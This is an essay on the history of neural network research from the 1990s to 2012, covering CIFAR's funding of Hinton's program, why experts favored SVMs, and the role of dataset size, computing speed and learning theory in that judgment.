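In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the vision researcher David Fleet and others proposed a new program called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. About fifteen people, including biologists, engineers and computer scientists, met at a Vancouver hotel to make their case to Mel Silverman, a physician who recommended programs to CIFAR. Silverman later recalled that the group fell silent and listened whenever Hinton spoke. He also liked that the problem was ambitious and that the group had kept working on it although most computer scientists thought they were wasting their time.

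That is a recollection from twelve years later, so the proposal is better evidence of what CIFAR thought it was funding. Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, quotes the proposal's aim to discover "how the brain learns and interprets visual information" and then use the results to build machines that learn as people do. The program was as much about brains and vision as about machine learning. Do writes that CIFAR predicted what AI might do for the world, but a sponsor could have approved this proposal without any opinion on whether networks would beat SVMs.

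The program's early members included Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, Max Welling and Ruslan Salakhutdinov. The Canadians included Richard Zemel, Brendan Frey and Nando de Freitas. Hinton led the program for ten years. In 2005 it held a week-long summer school in Toronto, where 28 students, chosen by competition, met almost all the leading researchers in the subject.

*Learning in Machines & Brains*, CIFAR's page for the program under its present name, dates the first renewal to 2008. CIFAR had the training results of 2006 as evidence, but it renewed the program four years before the ImageNet result of 2012, without knowing how the research would turn out.

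### What the program cost

Published figures for the program's cost differ by a factor of ten or more. One account puts it at about $10 million over ten years. CIFAR's own histories are full of praise for the program but don't give its cost. Government evaluations narrow the range of possible figures.

Industry Canada's *Evaluation of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research* (2013) records a federal grant of $25 million for the five years to 2012, about a third of CIFAR's revenue. Total revenue was therefore about $75 million, or $15 million a year. CIFAR had 14 programs in 2017 (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2017). If it had a similar number earlier and split all its revenue equally among them, each would have received a little over $1 million a year, with nothing left for staff and offices.

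The exact amount CIFAR spent on this program over ten years is unsettled. It could have been $10 million, though that would be near the top of the plausible range unless CIFAR favored this program over others. It could also have been $1 million, but not $100 million, which would have taken two thirds of the institute's revenue.

The high figure, $10 million over ten years, comes to about $67,000 a year for each of fifteen people. Discovery grants, the ordinary grants that Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC) gives to individual scientists, were often much smaller. A few of the 2009 computer-science awards listed in *All NSERC discovery awards in Computer Science in the last 5 years* (2013) range from $15,000 to $38,500 a year, so CIFAR could have more than doubled a typical member's basic research money. The low figure comes to less than $7,000 per person per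 year, which would pay for travel to meetings and not much else.

Even the low figure could have been valuable. CIFAR usually arranges two or three meetings a year for each program, and researchers whose colleagues think their subject is dead may need company more than equipment. But CIFAR did not pay for the revival alone. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada warned that CIFAR's share in any success is hard to determine, because other funders jointly support most of its projects and pay for its members' main research. In slides for *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, Hinton credited both NSERC and CIFAR with funding the basic research behind Canada's results.

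### Other funders

Neural networks had backers other than CIFAR, though some newspaper accounts have described it as practically the only organization willing to support them in 2004. One was the Gatsby Charitable Foundation, a British charity founded by the businessman David Sainsbury. In the late 1990s, when networks were deeply out of fashion, it funded a new research institute led by Hinton, their most famous supporter. He set up the institute, the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London, from 1998 to 2001, according to VideoLectures' *Geoffrey E. Hinton*. Its purpose was to understand the brain and learning in general, which again allowed a funder to support Hinton without endorsing one method.

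In the United States, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) supported work on neural networks through a robotics program. Larry Jackel, Vapnik's opponent in the two bets of 1995, joined the agency as a program manager in 2003 and ran Learning Applied to Ground Robots, in which several teams tried to make the same off-road vehicle learn to find its way. LeCun's team used convolutional networks to recognize distant obstacles. DARPA set the problem and let teams choose their methods, so a group using an unfashionable method could compete on results. Jackel had also managed LeCun's group at Bell Labs and knew better than most officials what these networks could do.

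DARPA went further in 2009 by starting a program devoted to deep learning. Results had been accumulating for three years, so an official could do this without defying the whole field. But many vision researchers were still unconvinced, and the 2012 ImageNet competition was three years away.

Swiss grants and European Union projects supported Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Lugano, Switzerland. The laboratory worked on neural networks throughout the period, including recurrent networks, which process sequences one step at a time. It did so without CIFAR's help, so the field would have survived if CIFAR had refused Hinton in 2004, though the field would probably have been smaller and progressed more slowly.

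Neural network supporters' stories of unfair treatment are mostly about rejected papers rather than rejected grants. AI grants did become harder to get after the 1980s boom collapsed, as Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM, and that must have hurt work on networks too. But the best-known grant refusal of the 2000s was for a dataset. Fei-Fei Li has recalled that she failed to win federal grants for ImageNet, and that one reviewer thought it shameful for Princeton to be doing such work. If her memory is accurate, the reviewers badly misjudged the resource that made the 2012 result possible, but their mistake was not prejudice against networks, since ImageNet was just as useful to people who trained SVMs.

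### The breakup at AT&T

The most damaging decision for neural networks in the 1990s may have been AT&T's decision to split into three companies in 1996, which was unrelated to anyone's opinion of the technology. Most of Bell Labs, which AT&T had owned, went to Lucent, a maker of telephone equipment. NCR, which sold the check-reading machines, became independent, and LeCun stayed with AT&T's new research laboratory.

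The timing was bad because that same year NCR built the digit-reading networks into its commercial machines, after a decade of work that included special chips. The people who understood the networks, the engineers who turned them into products and the people who sold those products then worked for three different companies. A firm that had kept them together might have tried larger networks on harder problems as computers improved.

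AT&T broke itself up for commercial reasons, and Vapnik's work on SVMs went through the same reorganization. SVM research suffered less because one person with an ordinary computer could make progress on it. Neural network research depended much more on a large team with its own data and hardware, so losing a single industrial group did more damage. Part of the decline in network research was therefore bad luck, but an outsider who saw LeCun turn to image compression could easily have mistaken the move for a judgment against networks.

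Companies changed direction quickly after the ImageNet result. In December 2012, several of them bid for a firm with no product that Hinton had just formed with two students. The journalist Metz (2021) describes the bidding in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*. Google won with $44 million, more than four times the highest plausible cost of CIFAR's entire program.

### Did funders follow the experts?

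Funders mostly rely on the same experts who review papers, so grants probably favored, to some extent, the methods that were popular at conferences. But Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and Schmidhuber all ran laboratories through most of the period, which would have been difficult if every funder had required a majority of experts to believe in neural networks.

NSERC and DARPA's robotics program were able to support dissenting researchers without special foresight about neural networks. NSERC could do so because its discovery grants were small and numerous, and funded a scientist's general line of work instead of a single project. DARPA's program judged vehicles by how they performed on a course.

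CIFAR took the more unusual approach of choosing a question and a group of people, then committing to them for years. Under the rules that Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada described in 2017, each program had at least five years before a panel of outside researchers decided whether to recommend renewal. A council of senior academics from many disciplines advised on new programs. The federal grant was not tied to any particular program, so no minister had to defend neural networks. CIFAR didn't hold its first worldwide open call for ideas until 2014, so in 2004 it helped researchers a great deal if the institute already knew them.

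Silverman, a physician, did not share the opinions of computer scientists, so he could give more weight to the quality of the group than to the reputation of its subject. But a physician impressed by how respectfully people listen to their leader could also end up funding a charismatic crank. Hinton's long record of serious work and his strong colleagues reduced that risk, and the proposal still had to get through CIFAR's council and board.

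One success cannot show that this is a better way to choose. CIFAR had perhaps a dozen programs at the time, and its histories focus on the ones that went well. A fair test would compare all its programs with what the same money achieved elsewhere. Evaluators tried to compare CIFAR with similar institutes in 2017 but couldn't, because the institutes were too different and published too little about their finances.

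CIFAR could also justify the program without thinking the experts were wrong. If the program cost $10 million and success would be worth $1 billion to the world, which now looks like a very low estimate, any chance of success above 1% would justify it.

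## First explanation: small datasets and slow computers made the verdict reasonable

The most charitable explanation is that the experts read the available evidence correctly. In the years after 1995, neural networks had no clear lead on most problems researchers could test, and they were awkward to train. On this view, people who moved to SVMs followed the evidence, which changed later because computers got faster and datasets got bigger.

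Geoffrey Hinton defended a version of this view in the same 2012 lecture in which he complained that a textbook neglected backpropagation. His support is some evidence for it, since he had more reason than almost anyone to blame his critics.

### Hinton's three practical problems

According to Hinton, machine-learning researchers in the late 1990s believed that backpropagation could not make good use of many hidden layers, because they could rarely get a network with several of them to do anything impressive unless it was convolutional. Recurrent networks, which had raised the highest hopes, were the biggest disappointment. Support vector machines worked well and took less expertise to use.

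Hinton accepted nearly all of these observations but rejected the conclusion. In his account, computers were thousands of times too slow, labeled datasets were hundreds of times too small, and researchers started training from weights too close to zero.

Hinton's figure of "hundreds" roughly fits some of the data people were using but overstates the gap for the rest. The ImageNet contest set had about 190 times as many images as the postal digits of 1995, but only about 23 times as many as the larger benchmark of 60,000 digits. ImageNet's photographs were also much bigger than the digit images.

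Small starting weights can stall learning in the early layers of a deep network. Each backward step of backpropagation multiplies the error signal by a weight and by the slope of the S-curve, which is never more than 0.25. In a chain of single units joined by weights of 0.3, each layer therefore shrinks the signal to at most 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 of its previous size. After five layers, at most about two millionths of the signal is left, so the earliest weights hardly change however long training runs.

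Real layers have many units, so signals from different routes add up and the shrinkage is usually less extreme. But making all the weights large doesn't solve the problem, because large inputs push the units onto the flat ends of the S-curve, where the slope is close to zero. The starting weights need to fall within a fairly narrow range. A researcher who didn't know this would have seen a deep network fail to learn and could easily have blamed its depth.

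Poor starting weights are the hardest of Hinton's three problems to excuse. Researchers in 1998 couldn't buy a computer a thousand times faster, but they could have tried different starting weights, although slow computers limited how many.

Hinton also thought that the two methods suited different kinds of problem. At one extreme, which he associated with statistics, each case has perhaps a dozen or a hundred measurements, the data are noisy and the underlying pattern is fairly simple. The main danger in these problems is mistaking noise for a pattern. An example is using a patient's age, weight and blood tests to predict whether a drug will help.

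At the other extreme, which Hinton associated with AI, each case is something like an image or a stretch of speech, with far more than a hundred measurements. Noise matters less, but the pattern is much too complicated for a simple model. Two photographs of the same cat from different angles may have hardly any pixels in common. The main difficulty is finding a good way to represent the data, and he thought it easier to let backpropagation find one than to design it by hand.

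For the noisy statistical problems, he thought it sensible to try an SVM or a Gaussian process instead of an ordinary neural network. So even the best-known champion of networks thought the experts had chosen well for a large class of problems. If his account is right, results from the period should show SVMs matching or beating ordinary networks on small, noisy datasets, and networks doing better on images, at least once there are enough images.

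### Twenty errors on handwritten digits

The standard image benchmark of the period was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. For a while the record belonged to an SVM. DeCoste and Schölkopf (2002), in *Training Invariant Support Vector Machines*, reported the lowest error rate that anyone had published on it. A year later, Simard and colleagues took the record back for neural networks. Their comparison included these results:

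| Method | Distorted copies added to the training data | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, one hidden layer | none | 1.6% |
| SVM | affine | 1.4% |
| Ordinary network, one hidden layer | affine | 1.1% |
| Ordinary network, one hidden layer | elastic | 0.7% |
| Virtual SVM | affine | 0.6% |
| Convolutional network | affine | 0.6% |
| Convolutional network | elastic | 0.4% |

The distorted copies are an easy way to get more training data, since a slightly slanted 7 is still a 7. An affine distortion shifts, stretches, rotates or slants the whole digit. For an elastic distortion, Simard and colleagues gave every pixel a random displacement, then smoothed the displacements so that neighboring pixels moved together. This imitates the small, uncontrolled movements of a writer's hand. The virtual SVM is trained once, then trained again with distorted copies of its support vectors included.

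Comparing the SVM's 1.4% error with the convolutional network's 0.4% exaggerates the networks' advantage, because 1.4% is a poor score for an SVM. Cortes and Vapnik had reported 1.1% in 1995 with a training set of the same size. The fair comparison is with the virtual SVM, which tied with the convolutional network at 0.6% when both used the same kind of distortion.

The network led only when trained with elastic distortions, and the comparison includes no SVM trained on them. Switching from affine to elastic distortions removed 40 of the ordinary network's 110 errors, so the record may be due as much to the extra data as to the network. Simard and colleagues would probably have accepted this reading, since they listed a large training set as the most important practice, ahead of using a convolutional network, and concluded that MNIST was too small for most algorithms to generalize properly.

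The last gap, between 0.6% and 0.4%, is 20 errors in 10,000 digits, which a quick check suggests could be luck. If a classifier makes 40 errors on 10,000 digits, the usual 95% range for its long-run average is about 28 to 52. For 60 errors, the range is about 45 to 75. The ranges overlap, so a skeptic in 2003 could have dismissed the new record.

That check is too pessimistic, however. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, a study that reconstructed 50,000 lost MNIST test digits, explain why. Both classifiers read the same digits, so only the digits on which one was right and the other wrong help to separate them. Let a be the number that only the SVM misread and b the number that only the network misread. The network is better, with 95% confidence, if

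a − b ≥ 1.7 × √(a + b).

Here a − b is 20. If the two classifiers shared no errors, a + b is 100 and the right-hand side is 17, so the gap only just exceeds it. If they shared 30 errors, a + b is 40 and the right-hand side is about 11, so the gap exceeds it comfortably.

The published error rates are rounded to the nearest tenth of a percent, so the real gap could be anywhere from 10 to 30 errors. A gap of 10 would fail the test unless the classifiers shared most of their errors. Many groups had also tried many methods on the same 10,000 digits, so the record was probably partly due to luck.

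The network was probably a little better at reading digits like these. But even if its lead of 20 errors were certain, it would be weak evidence about the two methods in general, because their training data differed. The test set was also narrower than it looks. According to Yadav and Bottou, half of it came from only 48 Census Bureau employees, whose neat digits caused few errors. The ranking therefore depended mostly on about 5,000 digits written by high school students.

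Yadav and Bottou also retrained a variant of one of LeCun's convolutional networks from the 1990s and tested it on the 50,000 reconstructed digits. Its error rate rose from 0.82% on the standard test set to 1.08%, a larger change than the gap between the two record holders. The ranking of different methods held up fairly well, though, so the benchmark was more reliable for comparing classifiers than for estimating their error rates.

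A sensible reader in 2003 would have called the contest nearly a draw. This fits Hinton's account only loosely, because digits are images and networks should have done better on them. He would presumably answer that digits are very simple images and that 60,000 of them is not many. That may well be right, but in 2003 nobody had yet collected the data needed to test it.

### Comparisons across many datasets

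*An Empirical Comparison of Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006) tested ten methods, including SVMs and neural networks, on many problems. The previous comprehensive comparison dated from the early 1990s, too early to include SVMs. The two best methods in the 2006 study were boosted decision trees and random forests. Both combine the answers of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases through a series of simple questions. For this sort of data, these methods were often a better choice than either SVMs or neural networks.

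The experiment is weak evidence about images, since its 11 datasets had about 50 measurements per case on average and never more than 200. Every method also trained on only 5,000 cases, although one of the problems had more than 500,000 available. *An Empirical Evaluation of Supervised Learning in High Dimensions* (Caruana, Karampatziakis and Yessenalina, 2008) called the results of this restriction "somewhat contrived". Caruana had helped design the original experiment.

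Their own study used the natural amount of training data for each of 11 new problems, with 761 to 685,569 measurements per case. The problems included spam filtering, predicting where bird species would appear and telling the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Random forests did best overall. Neural networks came second on average, barely ahead of boosted trees and SVMs.

To test how much the ranking depended on the choice of problems, Caruana and colleagues drew 11 problems at random from their list, allowing repeats, and ranked the methods again. They did this 20,000 times. Random forests came first in 73% of the draws, neural networks in 5% and SVMs in 4%. They concluded that networks, boosted trees and SVMs tied for second place.

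So in 2008 a careful expert had no reason to think that SVMs had made networks obsolete. Caruana listed the question as open in *Which Supervised Learning Method Works Best for What?*, a talk about such comparisons. But the expert had no reason to be excited about networks either. The 2008 study was a fair test only of small networks. Its networks had at most 32 hidden units, compared with 800 in Simard and colleagues' ordinary network, and its largest training set had 120,000 cases.

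One contest is more awkward for the charitable explanation. This is the NIPS challenge of 2003 that Radford Neal and Jianguo Zhang won with Bayesian neural networks. Guyon, Gunn and colleagues, in *Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge*, describe the design. The organizers, who included one of the inventors of the SVM, prepared five problems with two classes each:

- Arcene used mass spectrometry data, with 10,000 measurements per case and only 100 training cases.
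- Dexter was about classifying texts, with 20,000 measurements and 300 training cases.
- Dorothea came from drug discovery, with 100,000 measurements and 800 training cases.
- Gisette was about recognizing digits, with 5,000 measurements and 6,000 training cases.
- Madelon was artificial, with 500 measurements and 2,000 training cases.

Between 30% and 96% of the measurements in each problem were meaningless decoys. With so many measurements and so few cases, some decoys are bound to match the right answers by chance, and an ordinary network would use them.

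Neal and Zhang first reduced the number of measurements to a few hundred at most. Their networks averaged over many settings of the weights, so a coincidence that affected only some settings tended to have little effect on the result. The method also learned which measurements should have less influence.

Their best entry had an average error rate of 6.8%, with both classes counting equally. The next team, which used random forests to choose measurements and a kernel method to classify, had 9.1%. The winning entry also grouped similar cases into a tree, so its result wasn't due to networks alone, but Neal's simpler network entries still had about 8.2%. Most competitors used kernel methods, including 12 of the 19 high-ranking groups that Guyon and colleagues surveyed.

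This happened at NIPS, three years after the conference's organizers made their remark about titles, so researchers there could not say they had only seen networks lose. But it agrees with Hinton's account, because he said that networks are bad at separating patterns from noise but made an exception for Bayesian neural networks.

This contest is limited evidence about neural networks for two reasons. Contests measure the skill of the contestants as well as their methods. Guyon and colleagues found that groups using the same classifier got significantly different results, and the winning entry may partly reflect the expertise of Neal, who had written a book on Bayesian neural networks. The winning method also succeeded by averaging, which has little to do with why a deep network trained on a huge number of photographs won ImageNet, so an expert who changed their mind about networks because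 of this contest would have been right about 2012 largely by luck.

### Why more data changed the ranking

None of these comparisons could show how the methods would rank with far more data. The ranking was likely to change because the computation needed to train a kernel SVM grows much faster than the amount of data.

Bottou and Lin, in *Support Vector Machine Solvers*, explain where the cost comes from. Just to check that a proposed solution is correct, a program has to compare every training case with every support vector. On noisy problems, the number of support vectors grows in proportion to the number of training cases, at roughly twice the lowest error rate that the SVM could achieve. Suppose that rate is 5%:

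- With 10,000 cases there are about 1,000 support vectors, which makes 10 million comparisons.
- With 200,000 cases there are about 20,000 support vectors, which makes 4 billion comparisons.

Twenty times as much data therefore requires 400 times as much computation. Under some settings, computation grows with the cube of the number of cases, so the same increase in data requires 8,000 times as much. Bottou and Lin found that the best programs of the time came close to these rates.

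One pass of gradient descent handles each case once, so it takes 20 times as long with 20 times the data. Comparing a single pass with SVM training slightly favors networks, because a network needs many passes and a bigger dataset usually calls for a bigger network. Simard and colleagues made hundreds of passes through MNIST. But this mostly changes how large a dataset must be before the network is faster. If an SVM takes one hour on some dataset and a network takes ten, the SVM is more convenient. With 20 times the data, the SVM takes 400 hours and the network takes 200.

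Memory was another problem. Storing the similarities between all pairs of 60,000 digits would take 3.6 billion numbers, and for ImageNet's 1.4 million images it would take about two trillion. Good programs avoided computing most of them, but still had to recompute many of the rest whenever memory ran out. Caruana and colleagues ran into this problem in 2008. Standard kernel SVM programs could not handle some of their datasets, so they used an approximate program and allowed it 30 minutes for each setting.

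The computing time needed for training also affects how accurate a method can be. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007) divides a trained model's avoidable error into three parts. Approximation error arises because even the best model of the chosen type is imperfect, estimation error because the training data are only a sample, and optimization error because training stops before it reaches the exact minimum.

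They call a problem small-scale if it is limited by the number of examples, and large-scale if it is limited by computing time. In a small-scale problem there is plenty of time to find the exact minimum, so optimization error disappears and a method should be judged on the other two kinds of error. The postal digits were a problem of this kind in 1995, and such problems suit an SVM well. In a large-scale problem, finding the exact minimum wastes time that would be better spent on more examples.

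This favors stochastic gradient descent, which changes the weights after looking at a single random example. Ordinary gradient descent looks at all n examples before every change. To get within a distance ρ of the minimum training error, the ordinary version needs about log(1/ρ) changes and the stochastic version about 1/ρ. With a million examples, and ignoring constants that vary from problem to problem:

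| Distance from the minimum (ρ) | Ordinary: examples processed | Stochastic: examples processed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7 million | 1,000 |
| 0.000000001 | 21 million | 1 billion |

Stochastic gradient descent is much better at getting close to a minimum than at finding it exactly, and getting close is usually good enough because the training data are only a sample.

In a longer version of the paper, Bottou and Bousquet tried this on 781,265 documents. A standard SVM program took 23,642 seconds, or more than six and a half hours. Stochastic gradient descent took 1.4 seconds. Both had an error rate of 6.02% on new documents.

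Both programs were training the same simple SVM, without a kernel, so the result did not show that neural networks were better. The theory covers only convex problems in which the model is linear in its weights, which rules out networks with hidden layers. Bottou and Bousquet also left out approximation error, the error that learned features should do most to reduce. They showed that the crude training method people already used for networks becomes a good one when data are plentiful, but not that it would find good weights for a deep network.

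SVMs could also scale better than the standard programs suggest. Loosli, Canu and Bottou (2007), in *Training Invariant Support Vector Machines using Selective Sampling*, trained one on 8 million digits with a single processor by choosing which examples to learn from. Most of the digits must have been distorted copies, since MNIST has only 60,000 originals, but the training set still had more than five times as many images as the ImageNet contest set. So computing time alone doesn't explain why SVMs lost in 2012. It does explain why experts who compared the methods on a few thousand examples did so under conditions that favored SVMs, and why those conditions were disappearing. Bottou, in *Large-Scale Machine Learning with Stochastic Gradient Descent*, observed that datasets had grown faster than processor speeds over the previous decade, so that computing time had become the main limit.

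### From a verdict on the present to a forecast

All this is a good defense of the claim that networks were not the best method at the time, but it does much less to support the forecast that they never would be. People in computing knew that computers were getting faster, so if networks were losing because computers were too slow, experts had reason to expect networks to improve.

Simard and colleagues estimated in 2003 that hardware had become 1.5 orders of magnitude (about 32 times) faster in the eight years since the earlier MNIST experiments. At that rate, computers would be a thousand times faster than in 1995 by about 2011. The extra speed would also help networks more than kernel methods. With a thousand times the computing power, one pass of gradient descent can handle a thousand times as much data, but a kernel method whose computing time grows with the square of the amount of data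 can handle only about 32 times as much.

The experts' best defense is that nobody in 1998 knew how much computing power neural networks needed. Hinton put the shortfall at "thousands of times" in 2012, when he could work backward from the networks that had succeeded. As far as anyone knew in 1998, networks might have needed a million times more computing power, or no amount might have been enough. The supply of labeled data was even harder to predict, because it doesn't grow at a steady rate. Fei-Fei Li had to decide to build ImageNet, and the experts could hardly have known that she would.

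This is a good reason to have been unsure, but the experts who told Bengio "We don't do neural nets anymore", if he remembers correctly, do not sound unsure. They could have reduced their uncertainty with little effort by training a network and an SVM on 1,000 digits, then 10,000, then 60,000, and checking which method's errors fell faster. Neither of Caruana's comparisons varied the amount of data within a problem, so readers learned which method was ahead but not which others gained on it as the data grew.

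## Second explanation: too much weight on mathematical guarantees

Few experts seem to have tested whether neural networks improved relative to SVMs as datasets grew, although the test was easy to run. Perhaps they thought theory had already answered the question. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* (2017), LeCun wrote that this attitude had led machine-learning researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years. Neural networks had no mathematical guarantees, so researchers turned to methods that did.

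Experts had two theoretical objections to neural networks. Training was not a convex problem, so it might stop at a poor solution. A model with so many weights should also overfit, meaning it would fit chance patterns in its training data and then fail on new cases.

### Would training get stuck?

LeCun has used a tiny network in lectures to show why training is not convex. It has one input, one hidden unit and one output, with no S-curve, so the output is w₁ × w₂ × x. If the network is trained to output 1 when the input is 1, the error is (1 − w₁w₂)².

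Setting both weights to 1 or both to −1 gives an error of zero. Halfway between these two solutions, both weights are 0 and the error is 1. In a convex problem the halfway point can never be worse than both ends, so this problem isn't convex. The slope at the halfway point is zero in every direction, so gradient descent that starts exactly there never moves, even though better weights lie close by.

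Here the lack of a guarantee does no harm, because the two solutions are equally good and almost any random start leads to one of them. Large networks have the same kind of symmetry, since swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, leaves the output unchanged. A network with 800 hidden units therefore has at least 800 × 799 × … × 1 equivalent copies of every solution. Having so many minima is a problem only if training ends in one that is much worse than the best.

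Rumelhart and colleagues had reported in 1986 that training rarely got stuck in poor local minima, but their networks were small and shallow. Even supporters of the method worried about deep ones. In a 2007 chapter, excerpted on a Simon Fraser University course page, Bengio and LeCun wrote that training from random starting weights often appears to get trapped in poor local minima or plateaus. They thought narrow networks were especially prone to this.

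A plateau is a nearly flat region where learning almost stops, and someone who sees only that the error has stopped falling can't easily tell it from a minimum. If training is stuck in a bad minimum, the safest course may be to give up training the hidden layers, whereas better starting weights may be enough to fix a plateau. Hinton later blamed much of the trouble on starting weights that were too small. The skeptics were right that deep networks were hard to train, but the theory of convex problems didn't help much in explaining why.

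### Would a large network overfit?

The theory behind the second objection came largely from Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, after whom the VC dimension is named. The VC dimension of a class of models is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. A straight line on a sheet of paper can separate three points (not all in a row) into two groups however someone labels them. No set of four points allows this. For example, if the points are the corners of a square, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. The VC dimension of straight lines in the plane is therefore 3.

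The idea is that a model able to fit any labels at all gets no credit for fitting the ones it was given. Write l for the number of training examples and h for the VC dimension. In a common simple form of Vapnik's bound, every model in the class satisfies, with probability at least 1 − η,

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √( (h(ln(2l/h) + 1) − ln(η/4)) / l ).

Take 60,000 examples, the size of the MNIST training set, and a VC dimension of 60,000. The logarithm of 2 is 0.69, so the main part under the root is 1.69. For 95% confidence, the part with η adds less than 0.0001. The square root is about 1.3. Even a network with no training errors at all is therefore sure only to have an error rate below 130% on new data, which is true of every classifier. Smaller VC dimensions do better:

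| VC dimension | Added term with 60,000 examples |
|---|---|
| 60,000 | 1.30 |
| 6,000 | 0.63 |
| 600 | 0.25 |
| 60 | 0.09 |

Vapnik had a sharper version for models with few training errors, but with a VC dimension of 60,000 it also exceeds 100%.

Real networks were in a worse position than this example. The known bounds on their VC dimension grew at least in proportion to the number of weights. The ordinary network that Simard and colleagues trained on MNIST had more than 600,000 weights, about ten for every training image. Baum and Haussler (1988), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, had shown that the number of examples needed for a guarantee is roughly the number of weights divided by the acceptable error rate. Guaranteeing an error rate of 10% would therefore take about six million images. Simard and colleagues had a hundredth of that, and their network's error rate was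 1.6%.

This way of counting should have been an argument against SVMs too. The VC dimension of a linear boundary in n features is n + 1, and Cortes and Vapnik had used about 10^16 features. Vapnik addressed this problem with the margin, the distance the boundary has to keep from the cases. *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) gives a bound for this: if all the cases lie within a sphere of radius R and the margin is Δ, the VC dimension is at most about R²/Δ² + 1, however many features there are.

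With a radius of 1 and a margin of 0.05, the limit on the VC dimension is 401. For 60,000 examples, the term added to the training error is then about 0.21. That is far above the 1.1% error rate that Cortes and Vapnik measured, but it is low enough for the bound to rule out some error rates. Designers could also take clear guidance from the bound, because a wider margin lowers it and SVM training finds the widest margin. Neural networks had no comparable match between theory and training method.

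The theorem assumes the margin is known in advance, but nobody knows it until after training. John Shawe-Taylor, Peter Bartlett and others were working on fixing this by 1996.

Researchers also judged SVMs and neural networks by different standards. They accepted that the margin in SVMs protected them from overfitting despite their enormous number of features, but often judged networks by their number of weights. Nobody had shown that networks lacked a similar protection.

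### Doubts among the theorists

Some of the best people in the field saw this at the time. Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who later invented random forests, wrote an essay in 1995 about refereeing papers for NIPS. He listed important questions that he thought researchers had left open, including why heavily parameterized neural networks don't overfit and why backpropagation doesn't head for a poor local minimum. The two theoretical objections to neural networks were that they would overfit and that training would end in a poor local minimum. Breiman took it as an observed fact that networks often worked and asked for an explanation.

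Bartlett, then at the Australian National University, soon offered a partial answer to the question about overfitting. Bartlett's short NIPS paper, *For Valid Generalization*, observed that the VC bounds "seem loose", because networks often did well with far fewer examples than weights. The full proofs appeared in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* (Bartlett, 1998).

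His idea resembles the margin argument for SVMs. Suppose a network classifies most of its training cases correctly by a clear amount, instead of only just. Suppose also that for every unit the sizes of the incoming weights add up to no more than A. Then the error on new cases exceeds the share of training cases that the network failed to get clearly right by at most about

(cA)^(L(L+1)/2) × √(log n / m),

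where L is the number of layers, n the number of inputs, m the number of examples and c a constant. Bartlett ignored some logarithmic factors. The number of weights doesn't appear at all, so a network can have as many hidden units as it likes, provided the weights stay small.

This gave a reason for two tricks people already used. Weight decay keeps pulling the weights toward zero during training, and early stopping ends training before they grow large.

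Bartlett's bound was less helpful for deep networks, because the number of layers, L, appears in the exponent. The exponent is 3 for two layers and 15 for five. If cA is 2, a five-layer network needs about 17 million times as many examples as a two-layer one for the same guarantee. So by 1998 a reader of the theory had good reason to drop the objection to large networks, but no comparable reason to be confident in deep ones.

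In the 1980s and early 1990s, physicists developed another theory of networks by applying statistical mechanics, which describes the average behavior of huge numbers of particles, to a network's weights. Martin and Mahoney (2017), in *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas*, recall that this approach and VC theory both attracted a great deal of attention at the time. The physicists tried to calculate how well a typical network would perform. In some cases their results matched experiments along the whole learning curve, including sudden jumps in performance that a smooth upper bound can't show.

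Machine-learning researchers mostly dropped the physicists' approach when they moved to SVMs. Martin and Mahoney say it needed strong assumptions about the data, the calculations were hard, and its usual method had a reputation for lacking rigor. They also think VC theory was convenient because it let people study optimization separately from statistics. A mathematician could reasonably prefer VC theory for these reasons, but a rough prediction was more useful than a rigorous bound of 130% to anybody who wanted to know what a network would do.

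### The satellite meeting and LeCun's talk

In 2007, supporters of deep networks wanted to discuss the new training methods of 2006 at NIPS. They ended up with a satellite meeting in Vancouver on the afternoon of Thursday, December 6, between the main conference and the official workshops in Whistler. NIPS advertised it on its *Neuro-Thursday* page. The announcement listed successes and open questions, including what kinds of problem deep learning was suitable for.

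The meeting has become part of the story of how the field shut networks out, but the evidence from the time is thin. *NIPS workshops extended to 3 days*, a blog post from the period, says the unofficial extra day was added because there were too many interesting workshops to fit into two. A reader asked in reply why the organizers had turned down the deep learning proposal, and nobody answered on the page. Either prejudice or a shortage of rooms would fit these facts. If the organizers did reject the proposal, they still publicized the meeting and closed registration for it on the conference's own website.

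The next day, LeCun made the argument to a less friendly audience at a Whistler workshop on efficient machine learning (VideoLectures, *NIPS Workshop on Efficient Machine Learning, Whistler 2007*, 2007). In his talk, *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, LeCun (2007) told the NIPS community that it was suffering from an "acute convexivitis epidemic". He pointed out that people who worked on speech and handwriting recognition had used non-convex methods for years because they worked better.

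LeCun's main experiment used photographs of small toys, shifted around and set against cluttered backgrounds. There were 291,600 training images and 58,320 test images. The error rates were:

| Method | Error rate |
|---|---|
| SVM on the raw images | 43.3% |
| Convolutional network, one view of each toy | 20.8% |
| Convolutional network, two views of each toy | 7.8% |
| The same network with an SVM as its last layer | 5.9% |

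This was a far bigger gap than anything on handwritten digits. The comparison wasn't quite fair, though, because LeCun's own group had made the dataset and few vision researchers would have given an SVM raw pixels. They normally designed features for it first. LeCun's slide also favored networks on MNIST by listing the virtual SVM's error rate as 0.8%, when Simard and colleagues had listed it as 0.6% four years earlier.

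The last row of the table is the most informative. An SVM did very well when it used features that a network had learned. Fixed features had limited SVMs, not convex training or the wide margin.

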